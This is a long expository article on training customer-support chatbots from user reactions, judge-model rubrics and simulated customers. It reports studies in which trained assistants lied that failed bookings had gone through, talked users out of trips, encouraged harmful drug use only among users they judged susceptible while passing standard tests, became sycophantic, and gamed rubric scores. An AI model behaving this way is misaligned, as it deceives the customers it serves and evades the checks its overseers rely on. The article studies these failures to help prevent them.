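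Han and colleagues' figures show losses in both helpfulness and safety, although they write in their introduction that training maintained both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one, but only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, not the percentages. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which corresponds to a 56 per cent chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply. For the moderate version, the gap was 0.07 points and the chance is about 52 per cent.

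The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. It also began to end conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart reaction, because people tend to leave one when they sign off. The aggressive version sometimes wrote goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, and phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" became common. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

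In customer support, losing the questions would do more damage than the goodbyes, because it favours guessing at the problem over diagnosing it. Follow-up Likelihood as Reward can have the same effect. Han and colleagues also found that their heart-reaction model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a warm reply with the wrong refund date could easily score well.

### What the helpfulness and safety models did

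The training also used two other reward models, both based on comparisons by expert annotators. One scored helpfulness and the other penalised unsafe replies, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The safety model was included partly because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a correct one. Han and colleagues had tried to filter such cases out of the heart data, but this hardly helped.

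Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored replies to hostile prompts, the helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, and the heart model scored replies to ordinary conversations. A chatbot that sacrificed too much helpfulness or safety would therefore lose reward on the helpfulness or safety prompts. The usual penalty for diverging from the original model also kept the chatbot close to it.

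The helpfulness model apparently didn't score the replies to the heart prompts, so the chatbot was barely penalized for saying goodbye early in a casual chat. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the same reply scores well for helpfulness. A fond farewell to the customer with the late parcel would then earn no reward, however many hearts such farewells usually get, because it ignores the parcel.

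Han and colleagues ran no version without the two other models, so their results don't show how well those models worked as a safeguard. A firm without preference data could not copy this safeguard, because both models depend on human labels that it lacks. The clearest remedy in the results is a lower weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, the use of "bye" still nearly tripled, but the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

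### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and started to restore the earlier version the next day.

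OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The longer post of 2 May adds that the GPT‑4o update introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

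The thumbs data was therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, but it published no experiment with the ratings removed. Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models were sycophantic before any feedback training, along with an attempt that failed to find the same in OpenAI's base models. It also cites an analysis of HH-RLHF in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply the paid annotators preferred.

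The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' unease.

That trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has been trained to get thumbs-up ratings, it will score better on a test that counts them, whether its replies are better or merely more flattering. A support team that trains on satisfaction ratings needs a test based on a different measure, such as an expert's check of the answer against the customer's account.

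Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first post it promised to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for much more. It did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

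### A booking assistant that learns to lie

The OpenAI episode had too many causes to isolate one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied user approval under controlled conditions, using language models to simulate users. Over repeated rounds, the researchers had a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B talk to the simulated users, then trained it with KTO on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

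One of the four settings is close to customer support. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tend to rate the assistant badly if it admits the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. At other times it kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book.

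Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged people from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect. The database check required for WildReward's labels would catch the lies but not the discouragement, which contains no false claim.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them would give a good rating to harmful encouragement, and the chatbot could identify them from hints about their character in the conversation. It learned to encourage those users and gave normal advice to everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in publicly available safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to stop the behaviour,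 though it improved some of the test scores.

Williams and colleagues expected trouble in these settings, and they used small language models to supply the ratings. The study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this would happen with real people. The booking case needs the weakest assumptions because even a sensible customer can't see a failed tool call, as in Kongsilp's tests.

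In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for replies that could distort a user's beliefs or take over a personal decision, such as confirming a persecution story or writing every message in a romance. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of such replies got thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up comes too early to record such regret. The ratings comparison is observational and covers only people who chose to leave a rating.

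### Who reacts, and when

In 2026 another group at Meta reported that it had decided against training directly on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these models too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning:

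- Users skip the early reply that asks a clarifying question and put the thumbs-up on the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users often react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model favours flattery.
- The ratio of good to bad reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the model can score the type of conversation and ignore the reply.
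- A user who was already happy or unhappy earlier in the conversation affects the score of the latest reply.

The first two biases match what happened in the earlier Meta experiment, where the chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. They come down to one formula. If people leave a heart only when they are pleased, then

$$P(\text{heart} \mid x,y) = P(\text{pleased} \mid x,y)\; P(\text{heart} \mid \text{pleased}, x, y).$$

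The customer with the late parcel could receive one of two replies. The first gives the depot's address and pleases 90 per cent of customers, but only 0.5 per cent of those leave a heart because they hurry off to collect the parcel. The second is a charming apology that pleases 60 per cent, of whom 2 per cent leave a heart. The first reply therefore gets 4.5 hearts per thousand customers and the second gets 12. The classifier would rate the apology higher even though it pleases fewer customers, and more data would only reinforce this error.

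Nie and colleagues kept human comparisons as their main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The chatbot writes several replies, and the highest-ranked one becomes a training example. This still favours replies that attract reactions, but it gives the chatbot less opportunity to find new ways to exploit the predictions.

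The team was cautious partly because of its chatbot's twelfth version. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred that version's replies to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7 per cent of the time. With real users, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9 per cent. Since then the team has treated a win rate above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Any firm can copy this check if it trains a second reward model on different data.

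A company building a customer support chatbot should not copy Meta's goal of keeping people chatting, because a customer who is still writing after ten minutes may have an unsolved problem.

### Mouse movements and eye movements

Very few people tap an emoji, but nearly everyone who reads a reply on a computer moves the mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. Every tenth of a second, a website logged the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, the workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred.

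Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as how far down each reply the person had read and for how long. It predicted the preferred reply 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for models that used only the text. It reached 63 per cent with mouse data alone and 61 per cent with gaze data alone. Mouse data was most useful for long replies, where people have to scroll.

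The 64 per cent is somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the conversations they later used for testing. The version that kept every feature scored 61 per cent.

They also used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO that allows for unreliable labels. GPT-4.1 mini rated the models' replies from 1 to 10. Compared with SFT alone, training on the text-only predictions raised the rating by 0.12 points, and training on the mouse-based predictions raised it by 0.35. Adding eye movements reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. When people rated one model's replies to 30 prompts, they preferred the version trained on mouse and gaze data to the SFT model, and the SFT model to the text-only version. That test was very small, and the raters agreed only weakly.

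The workers' own stated preferences produced a gain of only 0.11, but this doesn't mean they are less informative than mouse activity. The predictions from mouse activity came with a confidence that the training method could use, while the stated preferences did not and were used in ordinary DPO.

For a firm without preference data, the main obstacle is that the classifier learned what mouse movements mean from those stated preferences, so the firm would first have to collect several hundred of its own. It would also have to show every new batch of replies to people, because the classifier can't score a reply that nobody has read. Support chats rarely show two replies side by side, and in the tasks with a single reply, the classifier could only predict whether people preferred that reply to the previous one, with 63 per cent accuracy on just 248 examples.

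### The same click can mean two things

Search engines have long treated some behaviour, such as clicking a result and staying on the page for more than 30 seconds, as a sign of satisfaction. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that this rule fails for AI overviews, the generated summaries above search results. A long visit to a page below the summary may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it was so good that the reader wanted to know more.

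The method has a language model interpret each action in context before it estimates the person's satisfaction. In one example, someone searches for a conference poster layout, views the summary for 43 seconds and then searches for colour schemes for a two-column poster. The model interprets the 43 seconds as a sign that the summary was too long, and the second search as a good sign because the person has adopted the layout that the summary recommended. A simpler version of the method treated the second search as a failure. In their feedback, the person said the summary was too wordy but did not tick "Not What I Wanted".

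Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the method on search logs with 6,589 ratings from a pop-up questionnaire. Its estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the best method that read only the query and the summary, and 0.29 for simple rules based on viewing time. Behaviour therefore adds information, but the estimates are off by more than one point on average on a five-point scale, too much to label a single reply with confidence. Using the estimates as a reward is future work.

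### What a support team could log

Support chats have their own equivalents of emoji reactions and thumbs-up ratings. Most can be read in two ways, and each leaves some customers out.

| What the customer does | Good reading | Bad reading | Customers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolls slowly through a long reply | Is following the instructions | Is hunting for the answer | Callers and screen-reader users |
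| Copies a return code | Is about to use it | Is about to quote it in a complaint | Anyone who writes it down |
| Opens the linked help page | Wants more detail | Got no answer in the chat | Customers who write by email |
| Asks the same thing in other words | Is checking a detail | Was misunderstood | Customers who give up at once |
| Closes the chat quickly | Has what they came for | Has lost patience | Customers on WhatsApp, where no window closes |

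Mouse tracking has the most obvious gap, because phones have no mouse. A reward model trained on mouse data would learn only from desktop customers. Scrolling and tapping data could partly replace it, but none of these studies tested that. The data would also leave out customers who refuse tracking, and a firm should ask permission before recording it. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

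To find out which reading is right, a team could ask a random sample of customers, a day or two later, whether the problem was solved, and train a model to predict the answers from the logged behaviour. The delay gives customers time to discover that the parcel never came. Random selection lets the team see who doesn't answer. If 10 per cent of desktop customers answer but only 2 per cent of phone customers do, each phone answer should count five times as much as a desktop answer. This corrects for the device and anything else the firm has recorded, but not for satisfied phone customers being more likely to reply than dissatisfied ones. Telephoning a few dozen of the people who never answered would give the team a rough idea of the size of this bias.

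## Policy rubrics and a judge model in ByteDance's customer service

Clicks and emoji show how a customer reacted to a reply, but not whether the reply followed the company's rules. ByteDance trains its customer-service chatbot on scores from judge models that read the service policy. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot, called OlaMind, and a test set called OlaBench. The method needs no preference pairs, but ByteDance's staff made thousands of judgements to build and check the judge models.

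### Strategies from the best agents

Gao, Shen and colleagues started from dialogues by ByteDance's best human agents, who had high resolution rates and five-star ratings. Because they considered the replies too noisy to copy, they had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, read each dialogue and write down the agent's probable reasoning and the strategy behind the reply, such as reassuring the customer first or asking for a missing detail.

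One model learned from 185,000 examples to produce this kind of reasoning for new conversations. General language models used the reasoning to write replies, and the best replies went into a 363,000-example SFT dataset.

The chatbot then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, with another round of SFT in between. Both reinforcement learning rounds used GRPO, in which the chatbot writes a group of replies to the same conversation, here 16. Training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the first round, judge models scored dialogue quality, policy compliance and the use of tools such as an account lookup. A fourth score came from a rubric written for each conversation.

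### A rubric for one refund request

A language model writes each rubric using the service policy and several reference replies of varying quality, generated by three models. The rubric has 8 to 16 items, each with a title, a description and a weight. Weights range from 1 to 5 for desirable behaviour and are −1 or −2 for faults.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an unopened kettle 31 days after delivery. The shop gives refunds for 30 days and store credit for unopened goods until day 60, and it forbids agents to promise exceptions. Reply A apologises, explains that the refund period ended yesterday and offers store credit for the full price. Reply B apologises and says that one day surely won't matter, so the refunds team will make an exception. A short rubric could score them like this:

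| Item | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the 30-day refund period has ended | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Offers store credit | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows sympathy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Promises or predicts an exception | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 11 | 0 |

Reply A becomes the chosen reply and B the rejected one. In symbols, with *w_k* for the weight of item *k* and *s_k* equal to 1 if the item applies to the reply and 0 if it doesn't, the total is

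$$S(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y).$$

The small negative weights are a weakness of this sum. If reply A also predicted an exception, it would still score 9, while a curt reply that correctly stated only the time limit would score 5. A firm that wants to rule out unauthorised promises needs a larger penalty or a separate check.

OlaMind's judge model is prompted to give one overall score from 1 to 5, using the weights as a guide to importance, instead of calculating this sum. This avoids a problem with some of the published items, such as "No Guarantees", which has a weight of −2 although it describes correct behaviour. Adding the weights would take two points from every reply that obeyed the rule. But an overall score doesn't show how much each item counted.

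The published rubrics also contain redundant items. In the rubric for a question about how many accounts a single ID card can verify, accuracy has a weight of 5. Two items about friendly forms of address also total 5, and three overlapping items against unnecessary content total 10.

### From scores to preference pairs

Gao, Shen and colleagues use the scores as rewards without building preference pairs. A firm could pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies to each conversation, but many replies will tie because the scale has only five whole numbers.

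*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes this further step for general instructions. For each of 130,000 WildChat instructions, a language model read replies of varying quality and then wrote a checklist with importance weights. The chatbot wrote two replies to each instruction, and a judge model scored each reply 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100. Averaging these scores makes ties rare. If a program could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, its result also counted. The reply with the higher weighted average became the chosen reply. DPO training used only the 40 per cent of pairs whose replies differed most on at least one item.

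After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 84.1 per cent of the requirements on InFoBench, a test of following instructions, up from 78.1 per cent. Training on pairs from the same judge model without a checklist lowered the result to 76.1 per cent, so the improvement came from the checklist. On AlpacaEval, pairs from a conventional reward model worked much better than checklist pairs.

In early trials, the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added one item to each checklist, gave it the maximum weight, and used it to require a direct reply without irrelevant material.

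### More than 16,000 human judgements

Gao, Shen and colleagues had experts score 200 random samples on the same scales as the judge model. The rank correlation between the experts' scores and the model's was 0.870 for dialogue quality, 0.892 for policy compliance and 0.914 for tool use, where 1 means that both put the samples in the same order. On 5,000 annotated items, the judges' accuracy was 91.7 per cent for business risk and 82.6 per cent for hallucination. Business risk covers replies that admit the company's liability, claim a false role, promise too much or insult someone. Hallucination includes invented facts and misused search results.

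These figures are encouraging but leave some doubt about whether the scores work as a training signal. A judge can correlate well with experts across 200 different samples by separating good replies from terrible ones, and still fail to rank 16 similar replies to one customer. Accuracy also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 20 per cent of the replies contained them, a judge that never reported any would be right 80 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't give the percentage for the annotated set. It also reports no human check of the rubric scores.

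The human work behind the scorers and their evaluation adds up as follows.

| Purpose | Items judged by people |
|---|---|
| Checking scores for quality, policy, tools and reasoning | 800 |
| Labelling business risk | 5,000 |
| Labelling hallucination | 5,000 |
| Training the hallucination detector | 4,468 |
| Comparing finished chatbots | 1,000 |

The total is 16,268, nearly twice the 8,400 judgements that the emotional-support study needed for its 2,800 preference pairs. The total excludes the daily checks of live conversations, and some items probably had more than one annotator. Most of the judgements concerned false or risky statements. For the hallucination detector's training data, people verified only the replies the detector had flagged, and other language models confirmed the rest.

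### Two rounds of training

The table shows OlaBench results for ByteDance's strongest version of the chatbot, which started from an unnamed commercial model. The first three scores run from 1 to 5, and the last two columns are percentages.

| Stage | Quality | Policy | Tools | Business risk | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.28 | 3.33 | 2.89 | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| First SFT | 3.81 | 3.43 | 3.28 | 11.1 | 43.9 |
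| First reinforcement learning | 4.25 | 4.15 | 4.10 | 13.6 | 38.1 |
| Second SFT | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.65 | 16.6 | 38.6 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.11 | 8.7 | 19.7 |

The first round of reinforcement learning rewarded only service quality, with no penalty for hallucination. After it, the chatbot had much better service scores than the original model, but its hallucination rate was 38.1 per cent, compared with the original's 23.7. Gao, Shen and colleagues blame too much exploration in this round. In their results, however, the SFT before it had already raised the rate to 43.9 per cent, and the reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. The two smaller versions of the chatbot show the same pattern. Perhaps the chatbot had learned to sound like an expert agent without having the agent's information. Its service scores rose even though it hallucinated more than the original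 model, so they were a poor guide to whether its replies were true.

In one example, a user can't find the app's "Gold Coins" section. After the first round, the chatbot invented a system policy to explain this and guaranteed that its workaround would succeed. The final version mentioned "optimization tests" and made no promises.

The second round added rewards or penalties for format, length, forbidden terms, business risk and hallucination. The total reward was

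$$R = Q + P + T + U + 0.2F + L + M + K + 3H.$$

*Q*, *P*, *T* and *U* are the scores for quality, policy, tools and the rubric, *M* is the check for forbidden terms, and *K* is the check for business risk. All six range from 0 to 1. *F* is 1 for the right format. *L* falls from 0 to −1 as a reply runs over its target length, and *H* is −1 if the detector finds a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. A flagged reply loses 3 points, which is the most it can gain from quality, policy and tools combined. This penalty is risky because the detector is wrong about one time in six, and a false alarm can make an excellent reply score worse than a mediocre one. Even so, the hallucination rate fell by almost half, though dialogue quality also fell somewhat.

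Removing one part at a time shows roughly how much each contributes. The overall score is the average of the five OlaBench measures, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Version | Overall | Policy | Business risk, % | Hallucination, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.64 | 4.19 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| Without the rubric score | 81.88 | 4.10 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| Without the risk score | 81.98 | 4.17 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
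| Without the hallucination penalty | 80.72 | 4.19 | 11.3 | 32.7 |
| One round of reinforcement learning | 80.70 | 4.02 | 10.9 | 25.4 |

The paper's text gives a rate of 27.7 per cent for the version without the hallucination penalty, but its table gives 32.7. The table must be right, because only 32.7 produces the overall score of 80.72.

The rubric made a modest difference of 1.76 points. The judge models scored quality, policy and tools separately, so the reward already covered much of what the rubric measured. A firm that used only a rubric might see a larger effect.

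OlaBench uses largely the same scorers as the training, which favours OlaMind over models that never trained on them. OlaMind's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 70.58, is therefore weak evidence that it gives better service. In blind comparisons, people preferred replies from the final version of OlaMind to those from the version after the first SFT, which supports the improvement within the project.

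Weights in this field are largely guesswork. *RL-ADA* (2026), which describes a dialogue agent for businesses, also adds up several rewards. It chooses the weights for stable training and doesn't test other values. It subtracts 3 points for output that the software can't parse but only 1.2 for skipping a customer's identity check, though a bank would presumably want the larger penalty for the skipped check.

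### Earning points and answering worse

Rubric scores are open to reward hacking even when the judge model applies the rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a medical chatbot. Three leading models, given the rubric, preferred the trained chatbot's replies to the original's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original's replies on 78.4 per cent. The trained chatbot had learned to include what the rubric listed, but its replies had become less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

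*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same when it added up rubric items for clinical consultations. Coverage of the listed items rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of the replies fell by 28. A customer service chatbot could likewise answer the kettle question by reciting the refund period, the credit rules, the warranty and the complaints procedure.

The brevity items in ByteDance's rubrics partly guard against this, as does the length penalty. If the target is 150 tokens and the allowed margin is 75, a reply of 180 tokens loses 0.4 points. The average reply shrank from 212 tokens after the first round to 156 after the second.

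A firm can check for reward hacking during training by having a stronger judge model from another developer score the same replies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the chatbot is probably exploiting the first judge. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out random rubric items at each step so that the chatbot can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training starts. The ByteDance paper reports no check with a second judge during training.

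### What the live tests isolate

Gao, Shen and colleagues also randomly assigned users to either OlaMind or ByteDance's existing chatbot, which was already based on a language model, to compare the two. Resolution is the share of sessions that users marked as resolved.

| Setting and version | Resolution | Transfers to humans | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support, first SFT | +11.79% | −2.55% | 5,000 |
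| Community support, final | +28.92% | −6.08% | 14,100 |
| Livestreams, first SFT | +8.10% | −1.88% | 17,600 |
| Livestreams, final | +18.42% | −7.12% | 8,800 |

This is stronger evidence than any judge model's verdict, and the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper gives no starting rates and doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had originally marked 40 per cent of community-support sessions as resolved, a rise of 28.92 per cent would bring that to 51.6 per cent if relative, or 68.9 per cent if in percentage points.

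The first SFT, which used no reinforcement learning, accounts for a good part of the gain. The rest came from the later steps, including the second SFT and all the reward terms. No live version lacked the rubric, so the tests support the procedure as a whole but can't show how much the rubric or any other scorer contributed.

As with FinVolution's calls, fewer transfers don't always mean that customers got better help. For one type of request, transfers fell by 26.32 per cent while resolution rose by only 8.18 per cent. If these are percentage points and no session counts as both, the share of sessions that ended with neither a solution nor a human agent rose by at least 18 points. The paper doesn't report how many customers came back with the same problem.

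*One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026), on chatbots for online shopping, has a similar limitation. Its 14-day test found higher satisfaction and fewer transfers, but it compared the chatbot with a system that looked up ready-made answers.

### A live trial of two reward designs

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports a comparison missing from ByteDance's tests. The technology company T-Tech trained the same model with different rewards to serve as an agent for a bank's referral programme, and tried two versions on real customers.

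Both versions had to support their statements with evidence. Human agents' replies were an unreliable model for this, because the records available to the chatbot fully supported only 74.8 per cent of the factual claims in them. Stoianov and colleagues therefore rewarded the chatbot for repeating only the supported claims. They measured precision *p*, the share of the chatbot's claims that had evidence, and coverage *c*, the share of the human agent's supported claims that the chatbot included.

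Rewarding precision alone made the chatbot evasive, and rewarding coverage alone led to hallucinations in 76.7 per cent of its answers. A common compromise is the harmonic mean, 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*). The final version used a different formula as the core of its reward:

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c).$$

Suppose one reply makes only supported claims but covers half of what it should, while another covers everything but has evidence for only half of its claims. The harmonic mean is 0.67 for both, but the second formula gives 0.65 to the fully supported reply and 0.50 to the other. Switching to this formula lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent.

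The next improvement came from support-quality assessors, who reviewed 674 answers. Their comments yielded 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring mistakes, such as not saying when a bonus would arrive. Ten of these checks caught faults that were clearly more common in the chatbot's answers than in human ones. Violations reduced the whole reward by a percentage, so a serious one lowered a good answer's reward by more than a bad answer's. Replacing a general score for following the rules with these checks lowered hallucination to 8.1 per cent and raised the share of responses that addressed the customer's need from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent.

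Training rewarded the rival version for resembling reference answers in structure, detail and tone. A judge model rated its replies above the final version's in 74.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. The judge's ratings had agreed reasonably well with people's on 1,500 pairs (a kappa of 0.63). With about 3,800 customers for each version, however, the rival closed 78.6 per cent of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4 per cent for the final version. Experts found critical errors in 2.8 per cent of the rival's conversations and 0.9 per cent of the final version's.

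A firm that built preference pairs from this judge's verdicts would have trained its chatbot towards the worse version. The two versions also differed in how they combined precision with coverage and how they penalised violations, so style alone may not explain the gap. In a later trial of the final version against the bank's old scripted bot, repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 per cent, which suggests that customers weren't simply giving up.

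Offline scores can predict live results in other circumstances. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between the two at the bank Nubank. The team there trusts a judge model only after people agree well enough on the criteria. The team uses the scores to choose between versions of a prompt, which gives a chatbot far less opportunity to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning does.

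### Feedback from agents at work

Support agents know the rules and can see the customer's account, so they can judge replies that an outside annotator can't. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 Airbnb support agents do this while serving customers. For each case, the agent saw two suggested replies in random order, marked which was better and by how much, said whether they would use it, and explained why. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day without a noticeable loss of productivity. At that rate, the group would take about 12 working days to label the 5,000 cases collected.

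The method still relies on human labels, but people do the judging as part of work the company already pays for. Training with ORPO on these labels raised a helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 when training used labels that annotators produced separately from live work. People preferred the new system's replies in 60 per cent of comparisons and the old system's in 33 per cent.

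Training on all clear preferences made replies more helpful, but they cited the right documents less often. When the team kept only pairs in which the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness rose less, but citations were better than before training. For support data, whether an agent would send a reply may therefore be a better label than which reply the agent prefers.

Support agents' corrections can also produce preference pairs without asking the agents anything extra. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that writes notes during a conversation. When an agent edits a note, the edited version becomes the chosen one and the original becomes the rejected one. Because some edits reflect only personal taste, a language model and human reviewers first remove pairs without a clear improvement.

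That filter matters, judging by another T-Tech project. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, trained a model to suggest an agent's next action, which the agent could accept or correct. Agents accepted 87 per cent of suggested button clicks but only 51 per cent of suggested messages. Of 9,370 rejections analysed, 37.2 per cent came from personal preference or concerned optional steps.

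Preference training on this feedback brought no improvement. SFT worked better. Adding 40,000 of the agents' corrections to the ordinary logs raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9 to 25.7 per cent. Borovkov and colleagues recommend more detailed feedback, such as graded labels. One extra button to separate "wrong" from "not how I'd put it" would let a firm drop those stylistic rejections before building pairs.

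## Simulated customers when no conversation logs exist

A company that is about to launch a service has no call outcomes, ratings or agents' corrections to learn from. It can still produce conversations by having a language model play the customer while the chatbot answers. Developers can then replay a conversation with a different reply at the same point and mark the reply that led to the better ending as chosen. However, language models that play customers tend to be more polite and cooperative than real customers, so a chatbot can learn to satisfy them without becoming more useful to people.

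### Writing the customer's part

The developers first write a profile, which the language model receives as its instructions. For the late parcel, the profile might contain:

- **Goal:** get the parcel or a replacement by Friday.
- **Facts:** the order number, and a tracking page that hasn't changed since Monday.
- **Temper:** polite at first, but annoyed by repeated questions.
- **Knowledge:** doesn't know where the parcel is or what the refund rules are.

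The last item is easy to forget. If the model playing the customer can see the order record, it may object to a false promise that a real customer would believe.

*SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit, turns one such profile into many. The developers fix the customer's problem and set politeness to rude, neutral or high, and a language model fills in the rest, such as name, age and urgency. In the toolkit's example, ten customers ask the chatbot to update their details, which requires it to verify their identity first, and ten ask general questions about plans, which need no verification.

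The customer model then writes an opening message and takes turns with the chatbot until the customer is satisfied or gives up, or the conversation reaches a length limit. The final score can come from the simulated customer, a judge model or a check of the company's test database.

### Branching at one turn

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, used simulated patients to train a chatbot in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people change their habits. Their procedure would work equally well for support:

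1. The chatbot writes several replies at one point in the conversation.
2. After each reply, the simulated patient and the chatbot continue for five more messages.
3. A judge model scores each version of the conversation.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless the scores differ by less than 0.1.
5. The conversation continues from the best reply, and the procedure starts again at the next turn.

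Both replies in a pair follow the same history and go to the same simulated customer. This removes the confounding in FinVolution's calls, where agents chose their replies to suit the customer. Branching also yields many pairs. *Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, got about 86,000 pairs from branching, compared with 10,000 from matching whole successful conversations with unsuccessful ones.

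*MUSIC* (2025) deliberately creates the worse conversation by altering the simulated user's message before the assistant sees it, so the assistant's answer doesn't fit what the user asked. No one has to score the result, but a reward model trained this way learns only about the kinds of fault the developers thought of.

Baruch and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating pairs and training with DPO seven times, and the chatbot's average score on two questionnaires rose from 3.45 to 3.98. The best version without the five extra messages reached 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). GPT-3.5 played the patients, scored the branches and filled in the final questionnaires. Each reply got only one continuation, which makes the labels noisy.

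### Two replies to a broken connection

Suppose a customer of a new broadband company writes, "My internet is down." Reply A asks which lights are on, and reply B suggests restarting the router. Unlike Follow-up Likelihood as Reward, a simulation lets the conversation run long enough for the question in reply A to help solve the problem.

Five simulated customers send this opening message but have different faults. Each talks to the chatbot twice, once after reply A and once after reply B, and gives a final satisfaction score from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

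| Customer | After A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cable, patient | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| Local outage, impatient | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty router, patient | 75 | 35 | 40 |
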